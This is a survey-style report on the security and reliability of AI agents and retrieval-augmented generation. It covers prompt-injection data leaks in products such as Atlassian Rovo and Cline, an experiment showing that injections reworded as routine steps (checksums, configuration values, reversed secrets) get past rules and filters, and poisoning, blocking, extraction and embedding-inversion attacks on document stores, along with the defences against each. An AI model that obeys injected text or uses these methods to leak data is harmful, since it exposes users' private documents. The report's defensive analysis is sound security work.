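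PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo, Atlassian's agent for its project-tracking and document products, had no control to stop it opening web addresses it had constructed itself. Hidden text in an uploaded file could make Rovo send tickets and documents to an attacker by adding their contents to the attacker's address and opening it. Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening pages. The chat showed no sign of the attack when the user reopened it. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

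### Demonstrations and actual thefts

Researchers demonstrated all of these product flaws, and none of the accounts identifies a customer who lost data. Incident databases can obscure the difference between demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it in an attack. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws that Capsule Security discovered in Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the flaws "were exploited in practice", but its summary mentions only the researchers' discovery and the vendors' patches.

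The clearest theft with a probable link to prompt injection involved Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that on 17 February someone used a compromised release token to publish an altered version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package several times.

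How the thief got the token is less certain. Cline used an agent with command-line access to sort its GitHub issues, and anyone could trigger it by opening an issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the researcher Adnan Khan had found a way to hijack this agent through an issue's title. The agent shared temporary storage with the release process, so an attacker could then steal the release credentials. Khan published the flaw on 9 February and, according to the AI Incident Database, says he tested it only on a copy of the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in a particular issue title, but SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The thief misused a real credential, probably obtained through injection.

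The small number of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because victims of an attack like ShadowLeak or the one on Rovo might find no trace of it.

### The Framing Gap experiment

Product demonstrations prove that a leak is possible but give no success rate. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured one for a simple agent in August 2026. They gave the agent a fake secret, called a canary, and a rule allowing it to send the secret only to one trusted host, then asked it to summarise a web page. Its tools were imitations that recorded each call without sending anything. Rahman and Kim ran the task in matched pairs, once with a clean page and once with a poisoned page, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned run.

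The first ten kinds of attack were openly worded, for example as a direct order to send the secret. Later attacks disguised the same leak as a technical routine. The page might describe the secret as a configuration value or as a checksum to append to the summary, or it might use a host name resembling the trusted one.

| Model | Openly worded attacks that succeeded | Reframed attacks that succeeded |
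|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| qwen2.5:7b | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| llama3.1:8b | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| gemma2:9b | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| mistral:7b | 26.0% | 27.5% |

A team that tested gpt-4o with only the openly worded attacks would have concluded that it was safe, although two of the reframed versions succeeded every time. All six models were old or small by August 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The difference between the columns is more informative because it shows how much a test result can depend on the testers' wording.

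Rahman and Kim rewrote the checksum attack five ways, and its success rate against gpt-4o ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, averaging 52. They calculate that an attacker who tried three of those versions would succeed about 96 per cent of the time. Yet 13 completely new framings failed in all 130 trials. When they inserted some of the same ideas into a page that already worked, the success rate rose as high as 60 per cent, so attackers gain more from copying a working page than from knowing the general technique.

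The rule protecting the secret had little effect. Reframed attacks succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time without it and 31.9 per cent with it, a difference no larger than the variation between identical runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the leak as a step in its task rather than as a disclosure. A stricter rule against passing on the secret "in any form" reduced leaks to zero. When the rule listed forbidden actions but omitted that phrase, 48.8 per cent of attacks succeeded.

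Rahman and Kim also tried some of the reframed pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a fake secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4 per cent. A different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt could explain the result, but they could not tell which. They checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, and the account had no connected tools, so the result is encouraging for that product but provides little evidence about agents that can send data elsewhere.

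### Defences that do not rely on the model noticing

Rahman and Kim compared several defences on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Reframed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Putting the web page in a separate input marked as untrusted | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections | 32.5% |
| A list of allowed destinations | 0% |
| Separate models for planning and reading | 0% |

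They dismiss the differences among the first three rows as noise, although the 17.6-point spread is larger than the 13-point swing they saw between identical runs. Either way, the defences that depended on the model's judgement let many attacks through, while the other two stopped them by design.

**Least privilege** limits the data and tools an agent has, so an attacker cannot use the agent to take data outside those limits. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should leave outside email out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it, which would have stopped EchoLeak at the retrieval stage. Such limits also prevent some useful answers or make them require extra permission. Ines's request, for instance, needs both an internal contract and a supplier's email. Data that the task requires remains exposed.

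**Limits on destinations** use code that checks where data is going and ignores its content. Disguising a secret doesn't help it reach a forbidden destination, so these limits are much harder to evade than filters that search outgoing text for secrets. Rahman and Kim built such a filter, and gpt-4o evaded it every time by writing the secret backwards. An improved version could decode the disguises they had anticipated, but it missed a simple letter-substitution cipher in every trial.

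A list of allowed destinations also blocks legitimate traffic to new places, and Rahman and Kim did not measure how many tasks would fail as a result. The main security gap is an approved service that passes requests on to anyone, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Another is an approved site where strangers can read what the agent writes, as in the GitHub case. Someone else can also buy an approved domain if its owner lets it expire. Lists are safer when they name specific recipients and functions instead of whole domains, and when the network enforces them for name lookups as well as web requests.

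A list of approved destinations also does not restrict which data each recipient may receive. The company assistant may write to the packaging supplier because it is a legitimate correspondent. An injection sent by the supplier could therefore make the assistant send a competitor's price list to an approved address.

**Separating reading from acting** means splitting the agent into a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted content. The reader processes that content without access to secrets or tools. If the planner sets the warehouse as the recipient of Ines's summary before the reader processes the supplier's email, text in the email cannot change the recipient, though it can still make the summary wrong.

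In Rahman and Kim's test, this design completed nine of ten clean tasks. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 60 to 98 per cent. They also mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, which is not included in their reported zeros. The task was unusually easy to plan because nothing on the page affected the next step. Following the shipment link in the supplier's email would be harder, since the planner cannot know the address beforehand. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design they adapted, fails to complete considerably more tasks of this kind.

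**Tracking where data came from** deals with the hostile supplier. The full CaMeL design adds software that labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted uses, then checks those labels before a tool call. The assistant could send the supplier's contract to the supplier but not the competitor's prices, even if the model had encoded them. This guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and stay attached to the data through every step. Once a model has read a secret, anything it writes may depend on that secret, so a strict system will block some harmless messages, while a lenient one may let a paraphrase through. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a customer usually cannot add this tracking to a closed product.

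These designs protect against different attackers. A list of allowed destinations would block Back-Reveal's request to the attacker's server. Splitting the agent would not help if the planner were the backdoored model and had access to both the user's memory and the web. Zhang and Pei recommend separating those permissions so that no single run can read private memory and contact an arbitrary address without explicit authorisation, but they have not tested how well this works.

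## Attacks on the retrieval system

Separating planning from reading can stop a supplier's text from changing who receives Ines's summary, but the content of the summary still depends on what the document search returns. An attacker who controls some of those passages can make the assistant quote the wrong late-delivery penalty or fail to answer. Someone who can only ask questions may still be able to copy documents out of the store, and someone who steals the search index may be able to turn its numbers back into text. These attacks don't require hidden instructions, although retrieved passages can also contain them.

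### From document to answer

A planted document usually has to get through five steps before it affects an answer:

1. Software splits each document into passages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested lengths from 128 to 512 characters, or roughly 20 to 85 words.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, also called a vector, and the software stores the vectors in an index.
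3. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the passages with the closest vectors.
4. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together, selects the best few. In tests by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the search found 100 candidates and the reranker kept five.
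5. The code puts those passages into the context window, and the language model writes the answer.

The system creates the passage vectors before it receives the question, so the search in step 3 can only compare overall similarity. A reranker can check whether a passage reads like a coherent answer. Early attack studies often left out splitting and reranking, so their success rates are a poor guide to systems that use both. Space is limited in step 5, and Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the order of passages and the way the code shortens them can push genuine evidence out.

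### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds passages to the document store so that the system gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Most later work builds on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker in that paper can add a few texts to the store but cannot read it or query the answering model.

*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) describes two ways into a company's document store. An outsider has to find an entry point such as an upload form, while an insider already has access and can skip the reconnaissance. Staff can also upload a poisoned file without knowing it. With the company assistant, this could happen when someone saves a supplier's proposal to the shared drive.

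A planted text has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to retrieve it, and then cause the model to give the false answer. In the simplest version of PoisonedRAG, the text is a copy of the question followed by a short passage that presents the false answer as fact. With five such texts per question in a store of 2.7 million, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of 100 test questions. When the planted texts contained only the copied question, the search always retrieved them, but the model gave the false answer only 3 per cent of the time. The attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time with the false passage alone, because the search retrieved fewer than half of the planted texts.

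Zou and colleagues' scoring slightly overstated the attack's success. They counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, including one that credited John Williams with a musical "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When they checked the replies by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

### Calculating the chance of success

For a single planted passage, the chance of success is the product of two factors:

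success = chance that the passage reaches the model × chance that it decides the answer once there

Zou and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of their planted texts were among the five passages that the model read. When only one of the five was planted, the model gave the attacker's answer 48 per cent of the time. If a single planted passage also reached the model about 96 per cent of the time, the attack would succeed about 46 per cent of the time (0.96 × 0.48).

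Anywhere from none to all five of the planted texts might reach the model, so the calculation has to cover each possibility. The table assumes that each text has a 96 per cent chance of reaching the model, independently of the others.

| Planted passages among the five | Chance that this many arrive | Chance that they decide the answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.5% | 100% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 90% | 15.3% |
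| 3 | 1.4% | 84% | 1.2% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.1% | 76% at most | Under 0.1% |

The products add up to about 98 per cent, close to the measured 97.

The size of the store affects only the first factor, and often only slightly. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages and still succeeded on 95 per cent of the same questions. Adding millions of passages on other subjects does little to protect the system, because few of them resemble the question as closely as a planted copy of it does. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The two results are compatible if the added documents covered the same subject as the question and so competed with the planted text.

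When the model reads more passages, a planted passage is more likely to be included, but so are genuine passages that may contradict it. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often once the system read more passages than had been planted, although an attacker can respond by planting more.

Reranking mainly reduces the number of planted passages that reach the model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of PoisonedRAG's texts that did so from 91 to 24 per cent. The attack's success rate fell less steeply, from 72.6 to 34.8 per cent, because the first planted passage has the largest effect. In Zou and colleagues' figures, going from no planted passages to one adds 48 percentage points to the success rate, while going from four to five adds only 10.

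Yang and colleagues trained the reranker on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. But they attached the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so that a planted copy of the question gave no advantage. A reranker used without this step may give less protection.

### Attacks built for realistic pipelines

Splitting documents further weakens the original attack. A 128-character passage holds about 20 words, so splitting can separate the copied question from the false answer. Nie and colleagues found that splitting and reranking together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 88 to 13 per cent.

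Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the full pipeline. Each part of the planted document makes sense alone and answers the question, so the attack still works wherever the system splits it. This attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time against the same model. When they optimised the text only for the nearest-neighbour search, success fell to 14 per cent, which suggests that the gain came from planning for the later steps. When passages were only 128 characters long, the full attack's success rate fell to about 80 to 86 per cent if the system embedded each passage separately, and to about 70 to 77 per cent if the embedding model read the whole document before the split.

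Yang and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They had a language model write a confident, tightly focused false passage, then used a program to alter about 1 per cent of its characters so that the reranker would score it higher. The attack succeeded 72.2 per cent of the time with five such passages and 58.6 per cent of the time with one. On a second set of questions, drawn from web searches, a single passage succeeded only 31.6 per cent of the time.

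Both attacks assume some knowledge of the reranker, but an attacker can often use a similar public model instead. Yang and colleagues tuned their texts on one reranker and tested them on another, and on one question set the success rate fell only from 72.8 to 65.8 per cent. Without the character changes, the attack needs no access to any reranker and still succeeded 63 per cent of the time in their main test.

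Other studies try to make a single planted document persuasive. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if its texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. Zou and colleagues' 48 per cent success rate with one poisoned passage among five suggests otherwise, unless the four genuine passages often lacked that answer. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one text per question, and one version describes the correct answer as outdated. This could be effective in a company's document store, where new contracts regularly replace old ones. But reranking cut that version's success rate from 85.8 to 3.0 per cent in Yang and colleagues' tests. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) instead gives the planted document a complete chain of evidence and signs of authority, so that it competes well with genuine sources that each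 contain only part of the answer.

In all these attacks, the attacker chooses the target questions in advance, and most of the tests use questions with one short answer. The attacker does not need the user's exact wording. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 87 per cent of the time when Zou and colleagues reworded the questions. Late-delivery penalties are a predictable subject, so a supplier could guess roughly what Ines will ask. Influencing a broad recommendation that draws on many documents would be much harder.

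The answering models in these tests, such as PaLM 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are old by late 2026. Newer models may be better at detecting conflicts between sources, which would reduce the second factor but not the first, because separate search components decide which passages the model receives.

### What defences against poisoning cost

Yang and colleagues tested several defences against their five-text attack, all on a system that already had a reranker.

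| Added defence | How it works | Attack success | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.2% | 2 seconds |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 63.8% | Not reported |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 69.2% | 15 seconds |
| TrustRAG | Groups passages by similarity to find planted ones, then resolves conflicts | 48.0% | 10 seconds |

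RobustRAG's poor result is partly due to the test conditions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that RobustRAG's guarantee requires genuine evidence to outweigh malicious evidence. In Yang and colleagues' test, about four of the five passages that reached the model were planted. RobustRAG may do better against a single planted document, but an attacker who can add one file can often add several.

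TrustRAG helped more, but it can also remove useful material. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) hid false passages among harmless text without copying the question. They found that TrustRAG reduced the attack's success but also made the system substantially less useful on questions that depended on retrieved documents. Yang and colleagues also tried to detect planted texts by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. Planted texts scored higher on average, but their scores overlapped so much with those of genuine texts that any cut-off would miss many attacks or remove many good documents.

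When a system combines keyword search with vector search, a planted passage must score well on both to be retrieved. This adds little protection against a passage that contains a copy of the user's question, because the copy matches both the keywords and the meaning. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests this defence against attacks optimised for both kinds of search, which is a stricter test than reusing attacks designed for vector search alone.

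Few studies examine how to keep planted documents out of the store. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 described attacks that begin by planting content, but only four of 56 defence papers proposed defences at that stage. The company could let only the legal department add files to the contracts folder and have the assistant answer contract questions from that folder alone. The assistant could then not retrieve a supplier's proposal instead of the contract, however well the supplier had written it. Approvals would take staff time, new documents would become searchable later, and a malicious or careless member of the legal department could still add a bad file.

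### Blocking an answer

A blocking attack makes the system refuse a question it could otherwise answer. A supplier might prefer this to a false answer, because Ines could check a wrong penalty against the contract but might accept a reply that the documents don't mention one.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document can make a system refuse to answer a question. The attacker can add and edit that document and can question the system repeatedly, but does not know which models it uses. The document starts with a copy of the question. A program changes the rest word by word, keeping whichever change brings the system's reply closest to a refusal, such as a statement that the context lacks information. The final text may look like nonsense and doesn't have to contain an instruction.

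The search returned the planted document for its target question more than 97 per cent of the time and never for unrelated questions. Models that scored higher on standard safety tests tended to be easier to block from answering. This is plausible because the attack exploits a model's tendency to refuse when an answer might be unsafe or unsupported.

The attack would be harder against many live systems than it was in these tests. The procedure can take up to 1,000 rounds with 32 trial texts each, or about 32,000 questions, and the system has to index the edited document each time. An outsider would struggle to do this unnoticed on a company assistant, though they could prepare the document on a copy of the system. In the main tests, the attacker also knew the exact question, which is realistic for a standard questionnaire but less so for free conversation. The 97 per cent retrieval rate comes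 from a search without a reranker, which might reduce the rate as it did for PoisonedRAG.

### Extracting documents by asking questions

In an extraction attack, a user copies the contents of the retrieval store by collecting the system's answers. The attacker needs only permission to ask questions. For example, a publisher's chatbot may be allowed to answer from a paid handbook but not to give the handbook away. The answers go directly to the attacker, so the attack does not need to send data to an outside address.

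*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacker's query into a part that steers the search towards certain passages and a part that gets the model to reproduce them. An attacker who wants a particular record steers the search towards its subject, while one who wants the whole store has to keep reaching new areas of it, at first perhaps with random text. Later queries can use what earlier answers revealed. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind by Jiang and colleagues.

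Researchers usually measure an extraction attack by the share of the store it recovers and the number of questions it needs. If 2,000 questions recover 500 of 1,000 passages, the extraction rate is 50 per cent, at four questions per recovered passage. *SNAPRAG* (2026) counts a passage as recovered once its score for overlapping word sequences exceeds 0.5, so a high extraction rate does not mean that the attacker has exact copies. The highest success rates can also depend on unusual access. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Peng and colleagues that leaked retrieved documents up to 94 per cent of the time, but the attacker had first planted a trigger in the model during fine-tuning.

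Qi and colleagues compare four defences, each with a different weakness:

- A minimum similarity score stops odd queries from retrieving anything, but a strict minimum also excludes moderately relevant passages that honest users need.
- An instruction in the system prompt not to reveal private text depends on the model following it.
- Summarising the passages prevents exact copying, but a summary can still contain the sensitive fact.
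- A second model can reject suspicious questions before the search, but it adds a step to every request and can miss an attack that looks like normal use.

### Testing whether a document is present

A membership test reveals whether a particular document is in the store. The attacker already has the text or knows much of it, so the sensitive information is whether the store contains it. If a clinic's store contains a certain person's letter, that person is probably a patient there. The presence of a draft contract in a company's store might reveal a planned deal.

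An attacker can test whether a system has access to a document by blanking out words in it and asking the system to fill them in. Another method is to ask questions that only someone with the document could answer. Xu and colleagues list examples of both. The main difficulty is false positives, since a model may guess a common phrase or know a famous text from training. Tran and colleagues describe a correction by Wang and colleagues that uses a reference system to estimate how hard the document is to reproduce without access to it.

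Membership tests are hard to prevent altogether because useful answers depend on what the store contains. Data owners can also use them legitimately to check whether someone has put their documents into a RAG system without permission.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its vector. The attacker needs the stored vectors, perhaps from a stolen backup or a badly secured database. A company that protects its documents but treats their vectors as harmless may therefore still expose the text.

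Vec2text, the best-known method for recovering text from a stolen vector, trains a language model to guess the text. It converts each guess back into a vector, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models and tested it on five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the most vulnerable model tested, it exactly recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalisation.

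The samples were only 60 to 80 characters long. Mistakes are more likely in longer passages, so these rates probably overstate exact recovery from a typical document store. But exact recovery is a strict measure of harm, since a reconstruction with several mistakes may still reveal a name and a diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered such sensitive details.

Attackers also have to know something about how the system made the vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that all the attacks it reviews need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. If the company uses a commercial model, anyone with an account can usually query it. Vec2text needs separate training for each embedding model, but *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that does not. The paper recommends storing embeddings only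 in databases that the owner fully trusts.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) discusses two ways to disguise the vectors. Adding random noise makes inversion harder but also distorts the meaning the search relies on. Multiplying every vector by a secret number does not help, because an attacker can remove the effect by rescaling each vector to length one. It is safer to give the index the same access controls, encryption and deletion rules as the documents.

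### Lost access rights

Oversharing can happen without any of these attacks. For example, Ines asks about supplier budgets and receives figures from a board paper that she could not open. The indexing program usually runs under an account that can read everything. If it copies the text without each file's list of permitted readers, the search ranks passages only by relevance.

Copying the list once is not enough, because people change jobs and owners delete files. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that was supposed to have been deleted. They describe this as a confused-deputy problem.

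This failure needs its own catalogue entry because defences against extraction would miss it. The question is genuine, so a filter for suspicious requests would not block it, and it closely matches the passage, so a minimum similarity score would not exclude the passage. Instructing the model to respect confidentiality also fails if the model has no information about who may read each passage.

The code has to check the user's rights before any passage enters the context window. The simplest approach is to search the whole index and discard forbidden results, but this can leave too little to answer from. If the search finds 100 candidates and Ines may read 4 per cent of the store, only about four will remain, assuming her rights are unrelated to the subject. Searching only the passages she may read avoids this problem but requires the index to store current permissions. Checking permissions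 with the source system for each question keeps them current but slows answers.

Xu and colleagues identify AC-RAG as a design that builds detailed permissions into retrieval. Retrieval Pivot, another such design, is for stores that link facts in a graph, and it checks permissions at every link because a permitted fact may lead to a forbidden one. Neither check prevents poisoning, since an attacker wants everyone who might ask the question to be able to read the planted document.

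## Retrieval failures that need no attacker

Even if nobody has tampered with the document store and the code checks every reader's permissions, the assistant can still give Ines the wrong late-delivery penalty. The contract may be missing from the index, the software may have cut the clause in half, or the model may have misread the right clause. These faults can all produce the same fluent wrong answer, though each needs a different repair.

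### The 2024 list and what it left out

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drew up an early list of these faults. They had built three systems: a tool for literature reviews, a tutor for a university course, and a test system that answered 1,000 biomedical questions. They found seven points of failure:

1. The documents do not contain the answer, and the system may answer anyway.
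2. The search ranks the right passage too low to return it.
3. The search returns the passage, but the code leaves it out of the context window.
4. The model has the passage but fails to extract the answer, typically because of irrelevant or contradictory text.
5. The model ignores a requested format, such as a table.
6. The answer is too general or too specific for the user.
7. The answer omits information that was in the context window.

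Barnett and colleagues discuss how to split documents, but bad splitting is not one of their seven failure points. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a fuller pipeline with a reranker and described 16 types of error: three in splitting, three in search, two in reranking and eight when the model writes the answer. They deliberately left out faults in the documents themselves, so a team that adopts their list has to add entries for missing and outdated documents.

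### Following an answer through the pipeline

No later stage can repair a missing or outdated document. If the company renewed the packaging contract in March but last updated its index in February, the assistant will accurately quote a penalty that no longer applies. Text can also be wrong when it enters the store. Barnett and colleagues' course tutor transcribed lecture videos with OpenAI's Whisper before indexing them. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, cites research in which Whisper fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations. A RAG system would search and quote such a transcript like any other document.

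Splitting can separate a fact from the words that identify its subject. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it too low. Splitting can also destroy an answer. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split documents into passages of 80 tokens and discarded very short leftovers. For 23 of 500 questions, this removed the answer before any search began. With 140-token passages, only three answers were lost. The drawback of longer passages is that they mix subjects. Letting neighbouring passages overlap, or splitting at headings and paragraphs, reduces the damage.

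The search may rank a good passage too low because the question and the document are worded differently. It can also return passages that cover only half of what the user needs. When Leung and colleagues asked about the finances of two companies, every top-ranked passage was about the same company. Splitting the request into two searches can help.

A system can find passages and still lose them while assembling the context window. When Leung and colleagues' system was asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, it found the relevant passages for both, but the reranker discarded one. The model then named the defendant sentenced to four years, although the other had received eight. The code may also drop passages to stay within a length limit, a weakness that Palanisamy and colleagues consider underexplored.

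Sources that reach the model may conflict. If the context window holds both the old and the new contract, the model needs a way to choose between them, such as their effective dates, but splitting documents into passages often removes that information. In the course tutor, Barnett and colleagues found that adding each passage's file name and position helped the model extract the right answer. A company could attach a contract's date and status in the same way.

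The model may also ignore or misread good evidence. Leung and colleagues' system invented a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient whose record described generally good health. In another case, it added two figures that should have been kept separate and overstated a company's debt reduction by $20 million.

Finally, the model may answer when it should decline. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system replied that the company had raised nothing, although the documents did not mention fundraising that month.

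The relative frequency of these faults depends on the questions, so a company can't assume that published proportions apply to its own assistant. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports an analysis of 200 errors from four sets of test questions. Failed retrieval accounted for 32.5 per cent, and in another 31 per cent the model had the right evidence and still gave a flawed answer. The rest came from how the system coordinated its steps. On TriviaQA, a set of mostly simple factual questions, the share from failed retrieval rose to 47 per cent.

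### Measuring each stage separately

Five measures help a team find the stage at fault.

| Measure | Definition | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at k | Of the passages needed for an answer, the share among the first k results | Missing documents, bad splitting, low ranking |
| Context sufficiency | The share of questions for which the final context window supports a definite answer | The same faults, plus dropped passages and unresolved conflicts |
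| Faithfulness | The share of claims in the answer that the passages support | Invention and misreading |
| Citation accuracy | The share of citations whose passage supports the attached claim | Claims attributed to the wrong source |
| Correct abstention | The share of unanswerable questions that the system declines, reported alongside the share of answerable ones it wrongly declines | Guessing and excessive refusal |

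Recall is easy to confuse with hit rate, which counts a search as successful if it returns anything from the right source. If Ines's answer depends on a contract and its amendment, finding only the contract counts as a hit, but recall is 50 per cent. Searching the results for the text of the answer is also unreliable because, as Muthyam points out, a short answer such as "5,000" may appear in many unrelated passages.

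An answer based on an outdated contract can pass all five measures if the testers take their expected answer from the same index, because the assistant finds the contract, reports it faithfully and cites it accurately. Testers can detect this fault only by comparing the index with the source system.

Suppose a team asks 1,000 questions that each depend on one passage. The search finds the passage for 900 of them, a recall of 90 per cent. The model uses the passage correctly 95 per cent of the time and never answers correctly without it:

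right answers = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86 per cent

Of the 145 failures, 100 come from the search and 45 from the model. A system with 95 per cent recall and 90 per cent correct use would also score 85.5 per cent, but 50 of its failures would come from the search and 95 from the model. A perfect model would add at most 45 right answers to the first system and 95 to the second. A team therefore can't tell from the final score alone whether to repair the search or the model.

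The final score also doesn't show how the system fails. A system that declines all 100 questions with missing passages scores the same 85.5 per cent as one that invents a wrong answer to each, though only the second misleads anyone. If the model guesses 40 of those 100 answers correctly, the score rises to 89.5 per cent even though the search hasn't improved.

Muthyam's experiment shows the same problem in practice.

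| Passages retrieved | Hit rate | Answer text present in context | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

The separate measures show that the search had improved, though someone who saw only the last column might wrongly blame it for the drop. Muthyam suggests that longer inputs overloaded the model or exceeded its limit. The model, flan-t5-base, was small and old, and the software cut its input at 512 tokens. Because the prompt put the question after the passages, a cut at the end could have removed the question. We can therefore infer little about current models from the size of the drop.

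Barnett and colleagues concluded that a team can validate a RAG system only in operation, because users will ask questions nobody anticipated. A set of test questions can still catch many faults before release if the team keeps adding questions the system failed to answer correctly in real use.

### What a single vector cannot represent

Some searches fail because the answer requires an unusual combination of documents. For example, a user might ask for every supplier that either has a warehouse in Portugal or offers refunds for late delivery. The documents that match may have little else in common.

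Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a fixed size cannot support every such combination once there are enough documents. Let n be the number of documents, k the number that a search should return, and d the number of values in each embedding. The search scores a document by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the query's. Suppose that, for every possible set of k documents, some query scores all of them at least 2γ above every other document. Then:

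C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents, and γ (gamma) sets the size of the required gap. The proof shows that queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around those queries cannot overlap. All of these balls must fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The space in the larger ball limits the number of queries, and therefore the number of sets the search can return.

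With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions to support every set of 10 documents, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Large web search systems usually use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, while the largest research embeddings have about 4,096. These figures are minimums, so the real requirement may be much higher.

To test trained models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, which contains 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a group of only 46, which can form 1,035 pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct documents among their first 100 results. When the store was reduced to those 46 documents, no embedding model found both correct documents for every question within its first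 20 results.

The theorem alone does not explain that second failure. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test and showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents, while the models they tested had at least 1,024. LIMIT therefore exposes a weakness in how trained models use their dimensions, well before they reach the mathematical limit. Training one model on similar questions barely helped.

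Neither result means that every kind of search must fail. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT because it effectively gives each word its own dimension. But its score on the 46-document version fell by more than 89 per cent when the researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms, and it then did worse than most of the embedding models. Combining keyword and vector search is a reasonable response because the two methods have different weaknesses.

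Rerankers also avoid the limit because they process the question and the documents together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a reranker, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. In a large store, though, a reranker ranks only the candidates from the first search, so it cannot recover a document that search missed.

The theorem also does not show which combinations will fail or how often people will ask for them. Most of Ines's questions depend on one or two clauses. A team whose users combine conditions with "and", "or" and "except" should worry more and include such questions in its test set.

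### Relevant passages that do not answer the question

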